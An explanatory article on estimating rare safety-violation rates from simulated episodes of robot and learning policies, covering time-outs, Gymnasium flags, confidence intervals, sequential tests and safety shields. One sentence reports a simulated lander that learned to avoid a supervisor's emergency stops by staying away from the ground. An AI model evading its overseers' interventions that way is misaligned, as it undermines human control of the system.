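# Estimating rare safety-violation rates by simulation: how many episodes to run and how to read time-outs

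## What a simulated safety test measures

A simulated safety test estimates how often an automated system breaks a safety rule. Engineers run the system many times in a computer model of its surroundings, count the runs in which it breaks the rule, for example by crashing, and divide by the total number of runs. The method suits robots, cars and aircraft, because physical crashes are expensive and a rare fault may take thousands of trials to appear. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2021) treats the system as a black box, meaning that the tester can see its inputs and outputs but need not know how it works inside. Estimating the probability of failure is one of the three tasks the survey covers.

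A simulated safety test evaluates a *policy*, which is the rule, planner or trained network that picks the system's next action. The *simulator* computes the next state of the world from the current state and that action, usually with some randomness to represent wind, sensor noise or the moves of other drivers. An *episode* is one simulated run. It starts in a state drawn at random from a *starting distribution*, which gives each possible starting state a probability, and continues step by step until something ends it. The *horizon*, T, is the largest number of steps the tester allows in an episode.

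Queue of Cars, a toy problem from *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* by Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), has all of these parts. (Reinforcement learning trains policies by trial and error, using rewards.) A car sits behind a slow queue, nine slots from its exit. At each step the policy can keep the car in the queue, which has a 50% chance of moving it forward one slot, or try to overtake, which has an 80% chance of moving it forward and a 10% chance of causing a collision that ends the episode.

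### The violation rate depends on the horizon and the start

A *violation* is any event that breaks the stated safety rule, here a collision. The test estimates the *violation rate*, the probability that an episode contains a violation by step T:

p(T) = Pr(violation at some step t ≤ T | policy, starting distribution)

If a driver overtakes at every step, the car needs at least nine steps to reach the exit, and each step before it exits carries a 10% chance of collision. The violation rate is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41.0%, with T = 5 and 61.3% with T = 9. When T is large, the car eventually leaves each slot, either by advancing (with probability 8/9) or by crashing (with probability 1/9), so the violation rate over nine slots is 1 − (8/9)⁹, or 65.4%. If the same driver starts three slots from the exit, that rate falls to 29.8%. All four are correct violation rates for the same policy, so a reported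 rate can be interpreted only if the tester also states T and the starting distribution.

Trained policies can make the dependence on T much sharper. Pardo and colleagues trained Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, to travel as far as possible in a fixed number of steps. It learned to throw itself forward just before time ran out, and would have fallen if the simulation had continued. A test with the same time limit can miss a fall that a slightly longer test would count.

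Recent papers include both conditions in their definitions. *Continue, Abort, or Fall* (2026), on humanoid robots that perform acrobatics, estimates the probability that no failure occurs within the next H control steps from a given state. This probability is one minus the violation rate over horizon H. The simulated runs start from the states in which each policy takes over in use. *Certified Stochastic Control via Covariance Steering with Pick-to-Learn* (2026) draws the initial state from one stated distribution and uncertain physical parameters from another. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) estimates the probability of a violation over a candidate set of starting states.

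The starting conditions also include the physical setting. Hao (2026), in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, trained a simulated robot arm to reach a goal behind two pillars. One group of policies was penalized in training for touching a pillar but not for passing close to it. These policies collided in 6.5% of episodes when the pillars had the training radius of 3 cm, and in 90.4% when the radius was 5.5 cm. The arm followed the same paths in both tests because the policies could not observe the pillars' size.

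### Goal, violation or time-out

When the first violation stops the run, an episode can end in three ways. The system reaches its goal, it commits a violation, or the clock reaches T with neither. The last of these is a *time-out*. For Queue of Cars, the probabilities given above lead to the following split for two simple drivers:

| Driver and horizon | Goal | Violation | Time-out |
|---|---|---|---|
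| Always overtakes, T = 9 | 13.4% | 61.3% | 25.3% |
| Always overtakes, T = 18 | 34.6% | 65.4% | below 0.1% |
| Always stays in the queue, T = 9 | 0.2% | 0% | 99.8% |
| Always stays in the queue, T = 18 | 59.3% | 0% | 40.7% |

A system can have a violation rate of zero whether it finishes its task or makes no progress. The driver who stays in the queue never crashes, but with T = 9 hardly ever arrives. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) describes a simulated lander that learned to avoid a supervisor's emergency stops by staying away from the ground.

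Many published failure rates add violations and time-outs together. Vielmetti, Cherenson and Panagou (2026), in *Stochastic Multi-Objective Kinodynamic Planning Against Adversaries*, define failure as either a safety violation or not being at the goal at the end of the horizon. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) defines it only by task completion, so a robot that runs out of time has failed even if it touched nothing. This may be the right measure for someone who wants a parcel delivered, but it does not give a violation rate, and readers cannot recover one from the total. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Really Need Immediate Resets?*, let navigation episodes end in success, collision or time-out at 200 steps. Their baseline policy succeeded in 74% of episodes in an unfamiliar test environment. The success rate alone does not show how much of the other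 26% was collisions, and their combined navigation score counts both kinds of failure as −1.

### Termination and truncation

Simulation software classifies the end of an episode slightly differently. Gymnasium is an open-source library that gives simulators a common interface. A call to `reset` draws a starting state, and each call to `step` carries out one action. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two reasons for an episode to end. *Termination* means that the system has reached a state in which the task is over, through success, failure or some other condition in the task's definition. *Truncation* means that the tester stops the run at a time limit, although the task could continue. Each `step` call returns a flag for each reason, named `terminated` and `truncated`.

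Until version 0.26, OpenAI Gym, the predecessor of Gymnasium, marked the end of an episode with a single flag called `done`. A training loop could use the flag to decide when to reset the simulator, but the flag didn't show whether the episode had reached a terminal state or timed out. Gym stored that information in a separate dictionary. According to *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API*, by the Farama Foundation, which maintains Gymnasium, many programmers never knew this because the documentation did not cover it. In July 2022, Farama checked the top four Google results for tutorials on DQN, a widely taught learning algorithm, and only one handled the two cases correctly. Farama then chose a change that would break old programs. A modified `done` would have let them keep running without an error message, so programmers would have had no prompt to fix them.

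The mistake does its damage in training. Many algorithms estimate the value of a state, meaning the reward still to come from it, and update that estimate with a target of this form:

target = reward + γ × (1 − terminated) × value of next state

Here γ is a discount on future reward. No reward can follow a termination, so the second term vanishes. After a truncation, the system could have gone on collecting reward, so the term must stay. Code that uses `done` in place of `terminated` drops the term in both cases, and the policy learns as if no reward could follow the time limit. Towers and colleagues give the example of a race. A car that would crash just beyond the finish line loses nothing if the finish is a termination, but treating it as a truncation gives the policy a reason to drive as though the race continued. In Hopper, an agent that treated time limits as interruptions learned from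 episodes of only 200 steps to hop for at least a million.

Newer libraries, including *Jaxnasium* (2026) and the related Gymnax from version 1.0, still return `terminated` and `truncated` as separate flags. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows a simulator in which an empty battery sets `terminated` and the step limit sets `truncated`.

A safety tester cannot tell from the `terminated` and `truncated` flags alone whether an episode ended in success, a violation or a time-out. Reaching the goal and falling over both set `terminated`. The Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits* allows `truncated` to cover a robot that leaves its permitted area, which a safety rule may well count as a violation, and it classes a time limit that belongs to the task itself as termination. According to the Farama Foundation's *v21 to v26 Migration Guide*, `truncated` is true at the time limit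 whether or not the system has also reached a terminal state. Both flags can therefore be true at once, and a tester who checked only `truncated` would count a crash on the last step as a time-out. The safe procedure is to log violations separately and to count a time-out only when the step limit ended the run and the log shows neither a violation nor the goal. With automatic resets in *Jaxnasium*, the observation returned at the end of an episode already belongs to the next one, so the tester has to fetch the true final observation from the side dictionary.

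### When the episode continues after a violation

Some simulators let the run go on after a collision. In Hao's robot-arm task the pillars have no solid body, so the arm can pass through one and still arrive. Hao chose this because, in early runs where a collision ended the episode, the policies without the closeness penalty went on colliding in every training episode and learned nothing worth comparing. Goal and violation no longer exclude each other, and the table needs four cells:

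| | No collision | At least one collision |
|---|---|---|
| Goal reached | safe reach | reach through a collision |
| Goal not reached by step 100 | safe time-out | collision and no arrival |

Only the safe time-out is strictly a time-out, since the cell beside it contains a violation. The share of episodes that reach the goal stays near 100% in this task even when a policy collides in 80% of them, so Hao reports the share of safe reaches instead. But that share doesn't distinguish time-outs from collisions. At the training radius, policies with the closeness penalty reached the goal safely in 94.3% of episodes, similar to the 92.5% for those without it. The remaining episodes with the penalty were almost all time-outs, whereas the policies without it collided in 6.5% of episodes.

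Whether a collision ends the episode may differ between training and testing of the same robot. Wang and colleagues let their robot collide several times per episode while it learns, but end the episode at the first collision when they evaluate it. An episode with several collisions still counts only once in the violation rate.

### From counts to an estimate

Suppose a tester runs n episodes and k of them contain a violation. If each episode has the same probability p of a violation, and no episode influences another, then k follows the binomial distribution, the same law that governs the number of heads in n tosses of a biased coin:

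Pr(k violations) = C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n episodes have the violation. The other n − k episodes either reach the goal or time out. Vielmetti and colleagues use this model inside a motion planner, treating each simulated run as one toss.

The natural estimate of p is k/n. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Error Estimates for the Monte Carlo Method* shows that this estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions of the test equals p. A single episode, scored 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, has variance p(1 − p). Variances of independent episodes add, so the count k has variance np(1 − p), and the estimate has a *standard error*, its typical distance from p, of √(p(1 − p)/n). Since p is unknown, testers use k/n in its place when calculating the standard error.

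The assumptions that episodes are independent and share the same violation probability p can both fail. If the policy and the simulator contain no randomness and every episode starts from the same state, 1,000 episodes will be identical and provide no more information than one. Pooling episodes from several trained networks combines different probabilities, because each network has its own p. Hao trained 30 networks for each reward design and tested each network on 50 goals. The analysis uses one result per network, which gives 30 results per design rather than 1,500.

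### Policies A and B

A tester runs two hypothetical policies, A and B, for 1,000 episodes each, with the same starting distribution and horizon, and stops an episode at its first violation.

| | Violations | Goals | Time-outs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 4 | 896 | 100 |
| Policy B | 9 | 990 | 1 |

A's estimated violation rate is 0.4%, with a standard error of 0.20 percentage points, and B's is 0.9%, with a standard error of 0.30 percentage points. On violations alone, A looks more than twice as safe. Counting time-outs as failures too reverses the ranking, with failure rates of 10.4% for A and 1.0% for B.

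We need a confidence interval built for small counts to judge whether 4 against 9 reflects a real difference in safety or whether two equally safe policies could easily produce it. The usual formulas are less reliable for counts this small. In lecture slides for an MIT course, Patera calls for more than five events before treating the estimate as normally distributed, and policy A has only four.

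With more time, some of A's 100 unfinished episodes might have reached the goal and others might have ended in a violation. Six violations among them would raise A's count above B's nine. The standard error doesn't account for this possibility, because it measures only the uncertainty about violations up to step T, when these episodes were still running.

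## How many episodes one test needs

A test plan starts with a claim, such as "this policy's violation rate is below 0.1%", for a stated horizon and starting distribution. The tester picks a confidence level, usually 95%, and calculates how many episodes to run and how many violations can occur with the claim still supported. The tester sets these numbers before running any episodes, because the confidence level no longer holds if they are chosen after seeing results.

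The calculations use a *confidence interval*, a range of rates computed from the data. A method for computing 95% intervals must produce a range that contains the true rate in at least 95% of repeated tests. The best-known method works badly when violations are rare.

### Why the textbook interval fails near zero

The textbook interval takes the estimate k/n, for k violations in n episodes, and extends it by 1.96 standard errors on each side:

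k/n ± 1.96 × √((k/n)(1 − k/n)/n)

The figure 1.96 comes from the normal distribution, which approximates a binomial count when the count is large. For policy A, with four violations in 1,000 episodes, the formula gives an interval of 0.01% to 0.79%. With three violations, the lower limit would be negative, which is impossible for a probability. With no violations, the standard error is zero, so the interval has no width whether the tester ran ten episodes or 10,000.

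Vasileva and Zuliani, in *An Evaluation of Estimation Techniques for Probabilistic Verification*, adjust the formula for this case by setting the standard deviation to 1/n², where n is the number of episodes. After 1,000 episodes without a violation, the adjusted formula gives an upper limit of about six in a hundred million. Yet a policy with a true violation rate of 0.1% has a 37% chance of producing no violations in 1,000 episodes. The adjusted formula ranks best in their comparison because it needs the fewest samples, but its interval is too narrow to support a safety claim.

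### Two intervals for small counts

The *Clopper–Pearson interval* uses the binomial distribution directly. Its upper limit, U, is the rate at which a count of k or fewer would have only a 2.5% chance:

Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ C(n, i) × Uⁱ × (1 − U)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.025

The lower limit, L, is the rate at which a count of k or more has a 2.5% chance. When k is zero, L is zero. In Python, `scipy.stats.beta.ppf(0.975, k + 1, n - k)` returns U, and `scipy.stats.beta.ppf(0.025, k, n - k + 1)` returns L.

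The *Wilson interval* keeps the normal curve but changes the standard error. It contains every rate p that lies within 1.96 standard errors of k/n, with the standard error calculated from p itself. Since p is above zero even when k is not, the interval never collapses. With z = 1.96, its limits are

(k + z²/2 ± z × √(k(n − k)/n + z²/4)) / (n + z²)

For 1,000 episodes, the three methods give these 95% intervals:

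| Violations | Textbook | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 0.38% | 0% to 0.37% |
| 4 (policy A) | 0.01% to 0.79% | 0.16% to 1.02% | 0.11% to 1.02% |
| 9 (policy B) | 0.31% to 1.49% | 0.47% to 1.70% | 0.41% to 1.70% |

For policy A, the Clopper–Pearson interval is about 5% wider than the Wilson interval. Nearly all of the extra width is at the lower end, which doesn't affect a claim of safety.

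Bai and Lam (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Intervals for Naive Rare-Event Estimators*, checked how often each interval contains the true rate. They set the rate at one in a million and simulated 100,000 tests at each of several sample sizes. All the intervals had a nominal level of 95%.

| Expected violations per test | Textbook | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
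| 5 | 87.0% | 96.3% | 98.0% |
| 10 | 92.6% | 96.3% | 97.5% |
| 30 | 93.1% | 94.5% | 95.5% |
| 100 | 94.5% | 94.9% | 95.5% |

The textbook interval also errs mostly in the dangerous direction, by underestimating the violation rate. With five expected violations, it misses the true rate in 13.0% of tests. In 12.5% of tests, the tester sees two or fewer violations and the whole interval lies below the true rate. The interval lies above the true rate, which is the cautious direction, in only 0.5% of tests.

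Testers often use a minimum count, such as Patera's, to decide when the normal curve is good enough. Bai and Lam point out that this reasoning is circular, because the tester has to infer the expected number of violations from the same small, uncertain count. They recommend the Clopper–Pearson interval when the confidence level must hold, and the Wilson interval otherwise. The Clopper–Pearson interval usually covers the true rate more than 95% of the time because counts are whole numbers, so no cut-off leaves exactly 2.5% on each side. For a safety claim, the upper limits of the two intervals are almost the same, so there is little reason to give up the Clopper–Pearson guarantee.

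### Planning for no violations

The smallest test that can support a claim is one with no violations. If the true rate is p and the episodes are independent, all n of them are clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out p and every higher rate at 95% confidence, the tester needs this probability to be at most 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p)

| Claim at 95% confidence | Clean episodes needed |
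|---|---|
| Rate below 1% | 299 |
| Rate below 0.1% | 2,995 |
| Rate below 0.01% | 29,956 |

Since ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, n is roughly 3/p. So if n episodes run without a violation, we can say with 95% confidence that the violation rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. At 99% confidence the 3 becomes 4.6, and showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes 4,603 episodes without a violation.

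The rule assigns the whole 5% risk of error to the upper limit, because a safety claim needs only that limit. The two-sided intervals above assign half of the risk to the lower limit, so their upper limit for 1,000 clean episodes is 0.37% rather than 0.30%.

The number of episodes a test needs does not depend on how complicated the robot is. Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2024), in *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts*, treat the simulator as a random-number generator that returns a failure or a success. Their upper bound on the failure probability, the one-sided Clopper–Pearson limit, applies equally to a toy car in a queue and to a robot hand with 20 degrees of freedom. Episodes without a failure can include time-outs, so a robot that never moves will also pass the test.

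A test that allows no violations also rejects many policies that satisfy the claim. A policy with a true rate of 0.05%, half the limit, completes 2,995 episodes without a violation only about 22% of the time. At 0.01%, it passes 74% of the time. To pass 95% of the time, a policy needs a true rate nearly sixty times lower than the limit.

### Allowing a few violations

A tester can reduce this risk by running more episodes and allowing some violations. The one-sided Clopper–Pearson limit gives the number of episodes, n, required for each number of violations allowed. In every row below, a policy whose true rate is 0.1% or more has at most a 5% chance of passing.

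| Violations allowed | Episodes | Chance of passing at a true rate of 0.05% | Chance of passing at 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 4,742 | 31% | 92% |
| 2 | 6,294 | 39% | 97% |
| 12 | about 19,440 | 82% | over 99.9% |

If the developers expect a violation rate near 0.01%, allowing one violation is worthwhile, because it requires 58% more episodes but cuts the risk of a wrongful rejection from 26% to 8%. If they expect 0.05%, they should plan for almost 20,000 episodes or make a weaker claim.

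Vincent and colleagues checked such pass rates on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot. They required its body to stay within a set height range in at least 70% of runs, and accepted a 20% risk of passing a policy that fell short. With these settings, a policy passes a ten-run test if it fails at most one of the ten runs. They generated 20 policies from random actions and repeated the test 1,000 times on each. The observed pass rates closely matched the binomial prediction, and policies below the 70% requirement passed less than 20% of the time. The calculated curves get steeper as the test grows to 50, 100 and 500 runs, so a longer test separates acceptable policies from unacceptable ones more sharply.

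### Measuring a rate takes longer than bounding it

A clean test of 2,995 episodes supports a rate below 0.1% but cannot distinguish 0.05% from 0.001%. Someone who wants to predict accidents across a fleet, or to check whether a software update halved the rate, needs an estimate with a small *relative* error. The standard error divided by the rate is

√(p(1 − p)/n)/p ≈ 1/√(np)

and np is the expected number of violations. A standard error of 10% of the rate therefore takes about 100 observed violations. At a rate of 0.1% that means about 100,000 episodes, 33 times as many as the clean test, and at 0.01% it means a million. Even then the 95% interval is fairly wide. With 100 violations in 100,000 episodes it runs from 0.081% to 0.122%. Importance sampling, which simulates dangerous conditions more often than they occur and weights the results to correct for it, can reduce these numbers.

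Because precision depends on the number of violations, a tester can fix that number and run episodes until the policy reaches it. Bai and Lam give an exact interval for this design. Its lower limit is the Clopper–Pearson one, and the tester calculates its upper limit without counting the last episode and its violation, because the test always ends on a violation. With a target of five violations, the exact interval contained the true rate in 95.0% of their simulated tests, the textbook interval in 95.7% and the Wilson interval in 92.5%. The textbook formula does better than Wilson's here but much worse when n is fixed, so the tester has to choose a formula that suits the stopping rule. The design works for a policy that is known to fail occasionally, but the test would never end if the policy never failed.

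### Comparing policies A and B

The Clopper–Pearson intervals for the two policies, 0.11% to 1.02% for A and 0.41% to 1.70% for B, overlap over most of A's range. However, two intervals can overlap a little even when the difference is statistically significant. A direct comparison uses the 13 violations from both policies combined. If A and B were equally safe, each violation would be equally likely to come from either policy, and a split at least as uneven as four to nine would occur about 27% of the time. Because 27% is above the usual 5% threshold for significance, the data do not show that A has the lower violation rate.

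The test was also too small to have had much chance of showing it. *Power* is the probability that a test detects a difference of a given size when that difference exists. For 80% power at the 5% level, the number of episodes per policy is about

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B)]/(p_A − p_B)²

where 0.84 is the value from the normal curve that corresponds to 80% power. If the true rates are 0.4% and 0.9%, n comes to about 4,050 episodes per policy, with around 16 violations expected from A and 36 from B. With 1,000 episodes each, the power is below one third. Smaller differences cost much more, because the gap enters the formula squared: telling 0.4% from 0.65% takes about 13,100 episodes per policy. A tester who makes many such comparisons at once also needs a stricter threshold for each.

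More episodes with the same horizon would not resolve A's time-outs. About a tenth of the new episodes would time out as well.

### Stopping when the result looks good

Except for the design with a target number of violations, the calculations so far assume that the tester fixed n in advance. Suppose a tester plans 2,995 episodes for the 0.1% claim and sees one violation. The table of allowances permits one violation in 4,742 episodes, so the tester runs another 1,747. If that brings the total to two violations, the tester extends the test again, to 6,294 episodes. Used on its own, each row of the table gives a policy with a true rate of 0.1% at most a 5% chance of passing. With three attempts, that chance rises to 9.4%.

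Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) describe the same problem in robotics in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*. Physical trials are slow, so researchers often run only 10 to 60 of them, and when two policies perform similarly, they are tempted to run a few more and repeat the analysis. With an ordinary test, this is a form of *p-hacking*, adjusting a study until it gives a significant result. *AnyRank* (2026), which ranks several robot policies by sequential testing, also warns that using the results so far to decide when to stop produces too many false positives unless the test corrects for it.

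A *confidence sequence* stays valid however often the tester checks the results. It is a series of intervals, one for each number of episodes n, with at least a 95% chance that all of them contain the true rate. An ordinary 95% interval has that chance only at a single n chosen beforehand. If every interval in the sequence contains the true rate, so does the one at which the tester stops. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that this guarantee is also necessary if the tester wants to be free to stop at any time. If the intervals had more than a 5% chance of missing the true rate at some n, a stopping rule could end the test at exactly that n, and the final interval would be wrong more than 5% of the time.

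Some confidence sequences are far too wide for rare events. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), on experiments that probe the inner workings of neural networks, gives a simple one that extends the estimate on each side by

√(ln(2/δₙ)/(2n)), with δₙ = 6δ/(π²n²)

Here δ is the total risk of error, and δₙ is the share of it assigned to each n, with the shares adding up to δ. With δ = 5%, the upper limit after 3,000 clean episodes is 5.8%, compared with 0.1% from the fixed test. Lowering it to 0.1% would take about 19 million clean episodes. It takes so many because the formula allows for the variance of an event that happens half the time, and rare violations vary much less.

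Methods based on betting do better. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of reforms in statistical practice, explains them as a game that is fair if the hypothesis under test is true, so large winnings are evidence against it. To test the claim that the rate is below 0.1%, the tester bets against the hypothesis that it is 0.1% or higher. The tester starts with a stake of 1, multiplies it by 0.9995/0.999 after each clean episode, and halves it after each violation. The average multiplier is 1 if the true rate is exactly 0.1% and below 1 if the rate is higher. In both cases, the chance that the stake *ever* reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. This follows from Ville's inequality, which *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) uses for this purpose. The tester can therefore check after every episode and accept the claim as soon as the stake reaches 20.

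Without violations, the betting test accepts after 5,987 episodes, and each violation adds about 1,386. A policy with a true rate of 0.05% needs about 19,500 episodes on average, close to the number in the fixed test that allows 12 violations. The fixed test rejects such a policy 18% of the time, whereas the betting test will eventually accept it if the tester keeps running episodes. The clean test of 2,995 episodes is the extreme version of the betting test. It stakes everything on each episode being clean, so it reaches 20 fastest, but it loses the whole stake after a single violation.

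*Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (2026) uses a betting confidence sequence to bound the safety cost of a new robot policy from data the robot collects while running an earlier one. The proof holds under any stopping rule, but only if the new policy stays fixed during the test and has never trained on the test data. The same conditions apply to simulated episodes. A developer who adjusts the policy after a violation has a new policy and must start counting again.

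Sequential tests can also compare two policies. In STEP, a method by Snyder and colleagues, the tester runs trials in pairs, one trial per policy, up to a maximum set beforehand. After each pair, the test either ends with one policy judged better or continues with another pair. If the evidence is still weak at the maximum, the test ends without a decision. In their experiments, STEP needed up to 32% fewer trials than other sequential methods.

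A later method, N-SCORE, keeps a running total much like the stake above. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, give each trial a score between 0 and 1. After each pair, they multiply the total by

1 + ξ × (score of the new policy − score of the old policy)

where ξ is a number between 0 and 1 chosen from earlier pairs only. A total of 20 is enough to declare the new policy better at the 5% level. They report savings of up to 70% compared with tests of fixed size, and up to 50% compared with sequential tests that record only success or failure.

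When policies A and B are compared, a clean episode scores 1 and a violation scores 0. With ξ fixed at 0.4, the total grows by 40% when only B has a violation and shrinks by 40% when only A does. If no pair contains two violations, B's nine violations and A's four bring the total to 1.4⁹ × 0.6⁴, or about 2.7, far short of 20. The total would have reached 20 at some point only if all nine of B's violations had come before the first of A's. The other 987 pairs contain no violations and leave the total unchanged, so the large savings reported for robot tasks may not carry over to rare violations. N-SCORE gains much of its speed from partial credit, such as how much of a task the robot completed. A safety tester would need a similar graded measure, such as the smallest distance to an obstacle, but would then compare average distances instead of violation rates.

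### Simulator error, dependent episodes and retraining

All these intervals describe the simulated violation rate. Vincent and colleagues assume that the simulator exactly reproduces the randomness the robot will meet, though they acknowledge that no simulator does. They correct for the mismatch by adding α to the upper bound, assuming that the real failure rate exceeds the simulated one by at most α. They tested this on Ant by varying the spread of its starting positions, and the corrected bound kept its confidence level whenever the true increase was no larger than α.

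The correction also limits how low a bound simulation can support. If α is 0.1 percentage points, 2,995 clean episodes support a real rate below 0.2%, and even a billion could not bring the bound under 0.1%. Vincent and colleagues suggest choosing α from past experience or by comparing simulated with real runs. But when the simulated rate is close to zero, confirming an α of 0.1 points from real runs alone takes about 2,995 clean ones, which would leave little need for the simulator.

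Dependence between episodes makes the interval too narrow. Suppose a tester generates 300 random street layouts and runs ten episodes in each. If the layout fully determines whether the car crashes, the 3,000 episodes contain only 300 independent results, and a test with no crashes supports a rate below 1% instead of 0.1%. For weaker dependence, survey statisticians divide the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of episodes per group and ρ is the correlation between episodes in the same group. With m = 10 and ρ = 0.1, the 3,000 episodes are equivalent to about 1,580 independent ones, and the upper bound on the crash rate is about 0.19%. Drawing a new layout for every episode avoids this dependence.

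The interval also applies only to the trained network that the tester ran, not to others trained from the same design. If a developer trains ten networks and all ten pass the 2,995-episode test, the developer has good evidence about each network but only ten results about the training method. By the same zero-violation formula, ten passes out of ten show with 95% confidence only that no more than 26% of future training runs would produce a network that fails the test.

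## Refuelling robots with a safety shield: how the time limit changes the result

Running more episodes gives a more precise violation rate for one time limit, but no information about what happens after that limit. For example, a battery-powered robot that heads straight for its goal may run out of charge on the way, while one that turns back to recharge takes longer and may still be driving when the episode reaches its time limit. With a short limit, the robot that recharges can look useless even if its battery never runs flat.

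### How a shield works

A *shield* is a filter between a policy and the robot it controls. At each step it blocks every action that could lead to a violation, and the policy chooses among the rest. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) added shields to trained networks that control robots with noisy or limited sensors.

The shield keeps a list of every state the robot could be in, given its past actions and sensor readings. It permits an action only if, whatever the result, some policy is still certain to avoid a violation and reaches the goal with probability 1. Suppose a robot has three units of charge, uses one per move, and could be as far as three moves from the nearest charging station. The shield then blocks any move that might take it further away, even if the robot is probably fewer than three moves from the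 station.

To build the shield, a developer needs to know which transitions are possible but not how likely they are. The shield therefore treats a one-in-a-million risk the same as an even chance.

Carr and colleagues trained policies on six grid-world tasks with REINFORCE, a basic learning algorithm. An average of 3,153 of the 5,000 training episodes contained a violation without a shield, and none did with it. When they gradually switched the shield off during training, the average was 27.

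The shield guarantees safety at every step. It also guarantees that a policy that keeps trying every permitted action will eventually reach the goal, but Carr and colleagues give no upper limit on how many steps this takes. In one task, Evade, a robot has to reach an escape door before a faster robot catches it. With a limit of 350 steps, a shielded policy that picked permitted actions at random reached the door in only 8% of episodes. The other 92% were time-outs, since the shield rules out violations.

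### Refuel: short episodes favour a gamble

In the Refuel task, a rover crosses a six-by-six grid from one corner to the opposite one and has to avoid an obstacle on the diagonal. Its battery holds eight units of energy. Every move uses some, and the rover can recharge fully at fixed stations. Its readings of position and battery level are noisy. An episode ends when the rover arrives, hits the obstacle or runs out of energy.

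Carr and colleagues normally stopped episodes at 100 steps, but they also trained policies with other limits. When episodes were very short, the unshielded policy scored better. It risked running out of fuel, but in many runs it reached the goal in under 13 steps. The shielded rover turned back to recharge whenever it might stray too far from a station. It often needed several attempts to get across, and with the shortest limits it never arrived. The unshielded policy's advantage shrank as the limit grew, because the shielded rover had more chances for its moves to turn out well.

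The average score doesn't show the difference in safety, because the rover earns 10 points for reaching the goal and nothing otherwise. An empty battery and a time-out both score zero, so the average is ten times the share of episodes that reach the goal.

Changing the time limit in this experiment also changed the policy, because the limit applied during learning as well as testing. To measure the limit's effect on the test alone, an evaluator would train one policy, keep it fixed and run it with several limits.

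### An electric car in Manhattan

Ajdarów, Brlej and Novotný (2023), in *Shielding in Resource-Constrained Goal POMDPs*, ran a larger version of the same problem. (A POMDP is a decision problem in which the system cannot fully observe its state.) An electric car drives through Manhattan between 42nd and 116th Street, choosing a direction at each intersection. The energy it uses on each stretch of road depends on traffic, which it cannot observe directly. A planner called POMCP chooses each turn by simulating many possible futures. Ajdarów and colleagues ran the planner 100 times with a shield meant to keep the battery from running out and 100 times without it, with a limit of 1,000 decisions per run.

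The paper reports how many runs kept some charge and how many reached the goal. A car with an empty battery can no longer reach the goal, so subtracting the second number from the first gives the number of time-outs. The table also includes the paper's underwater vehicle, which drifts with ocean currents on a 20-by-20 grid and has a limit of 100 decisions.

| Task | Planner | Goal | Battery empty | Time-out |
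|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underwater vehicle | Unshielded | 5 | 94 | 1 |
| Underwater vehicle | Shielded | 87 | 0 | 13 |
| Manhattan car | Unshielded | 56 | 1 | 43 |
| Manhattan car | Shielded | 50 | 0 | 50 |

The shield makes the underwater vehicle much safer and much more likely to reach its goal, because the unshielded planner nearly always runs out of energy. In Manhattan, the unshielded planner reaches the goal slightly more often. Ajdarów and colleagues explain that it takes a quick route with a small risk of emptying the battery, while the shielded planner makes slower progress along a safe route.

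This explanation is plausible, but 100 runs are too few to confirm it. If both planners were equally likely to arrive, a gap of six or more runs would occur over 40% of the time. The difference in violations, one against none, is even weaker evidence. The one-sided 95% upper bound on the violation rate is 3.0% with no violations in 100 runs and 4.7% with one. The case for the shielded car's safety rests on the proof that its shield never permits an action that could empty the battery.

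### Zero unsafe states in ten runs

Sheng, Parker and Feng (2023), in *Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding*, also added shields to POMCP and tested them on Refuel and other tasks, averaging each result over ten runs. None of their shielded planners reached an unsafe state, but ten runs without a violation, taken alone, only give an upper bound of about 26% on the violation rate.

The shields come with a proof of safety, but one version depends on an approximation. At the start, the planner represents the robot's possible positions by a sample of 10,000, and if this sample misses a position, the shield may permit an unsafe action. Sheng and colleagues acknowledge this risk and say a large enough sample can guarantee safety. Ten runs are far too few to check whether 10,000 is enough.

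Their safety measure also differs from a violation rate because it counts every occurrence of an unsafe state. On a 12-by-12 version of Refuel, the unshielded planner averaged 192.1 unsafe states per run and a score of −199.0. The robot loses one point for each move and for each step it stands still with an empty battery. These figures would fit a robot that runs out of power after a few moves and then stands still for the rest of a run of about 200 steps. In that case, the measure would count a single violation about 192 times.

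Scores also varied widely among the shielded planners. Reaching the target earns 1,000 points. On a nine-by-nine grid, one shielded planner scored 904.5 and another scored −261.6, though neither entered an unsafe state. The negative score suggests that the second planner rarely or never reached the target.

### When a known model replaces simulation

A shield that blocks every possible risk can leave a policy with very little choice. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, design shields that keep the total probability of a violation below a chosen limit. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a model that gives the probability of each next state for every state and action.)

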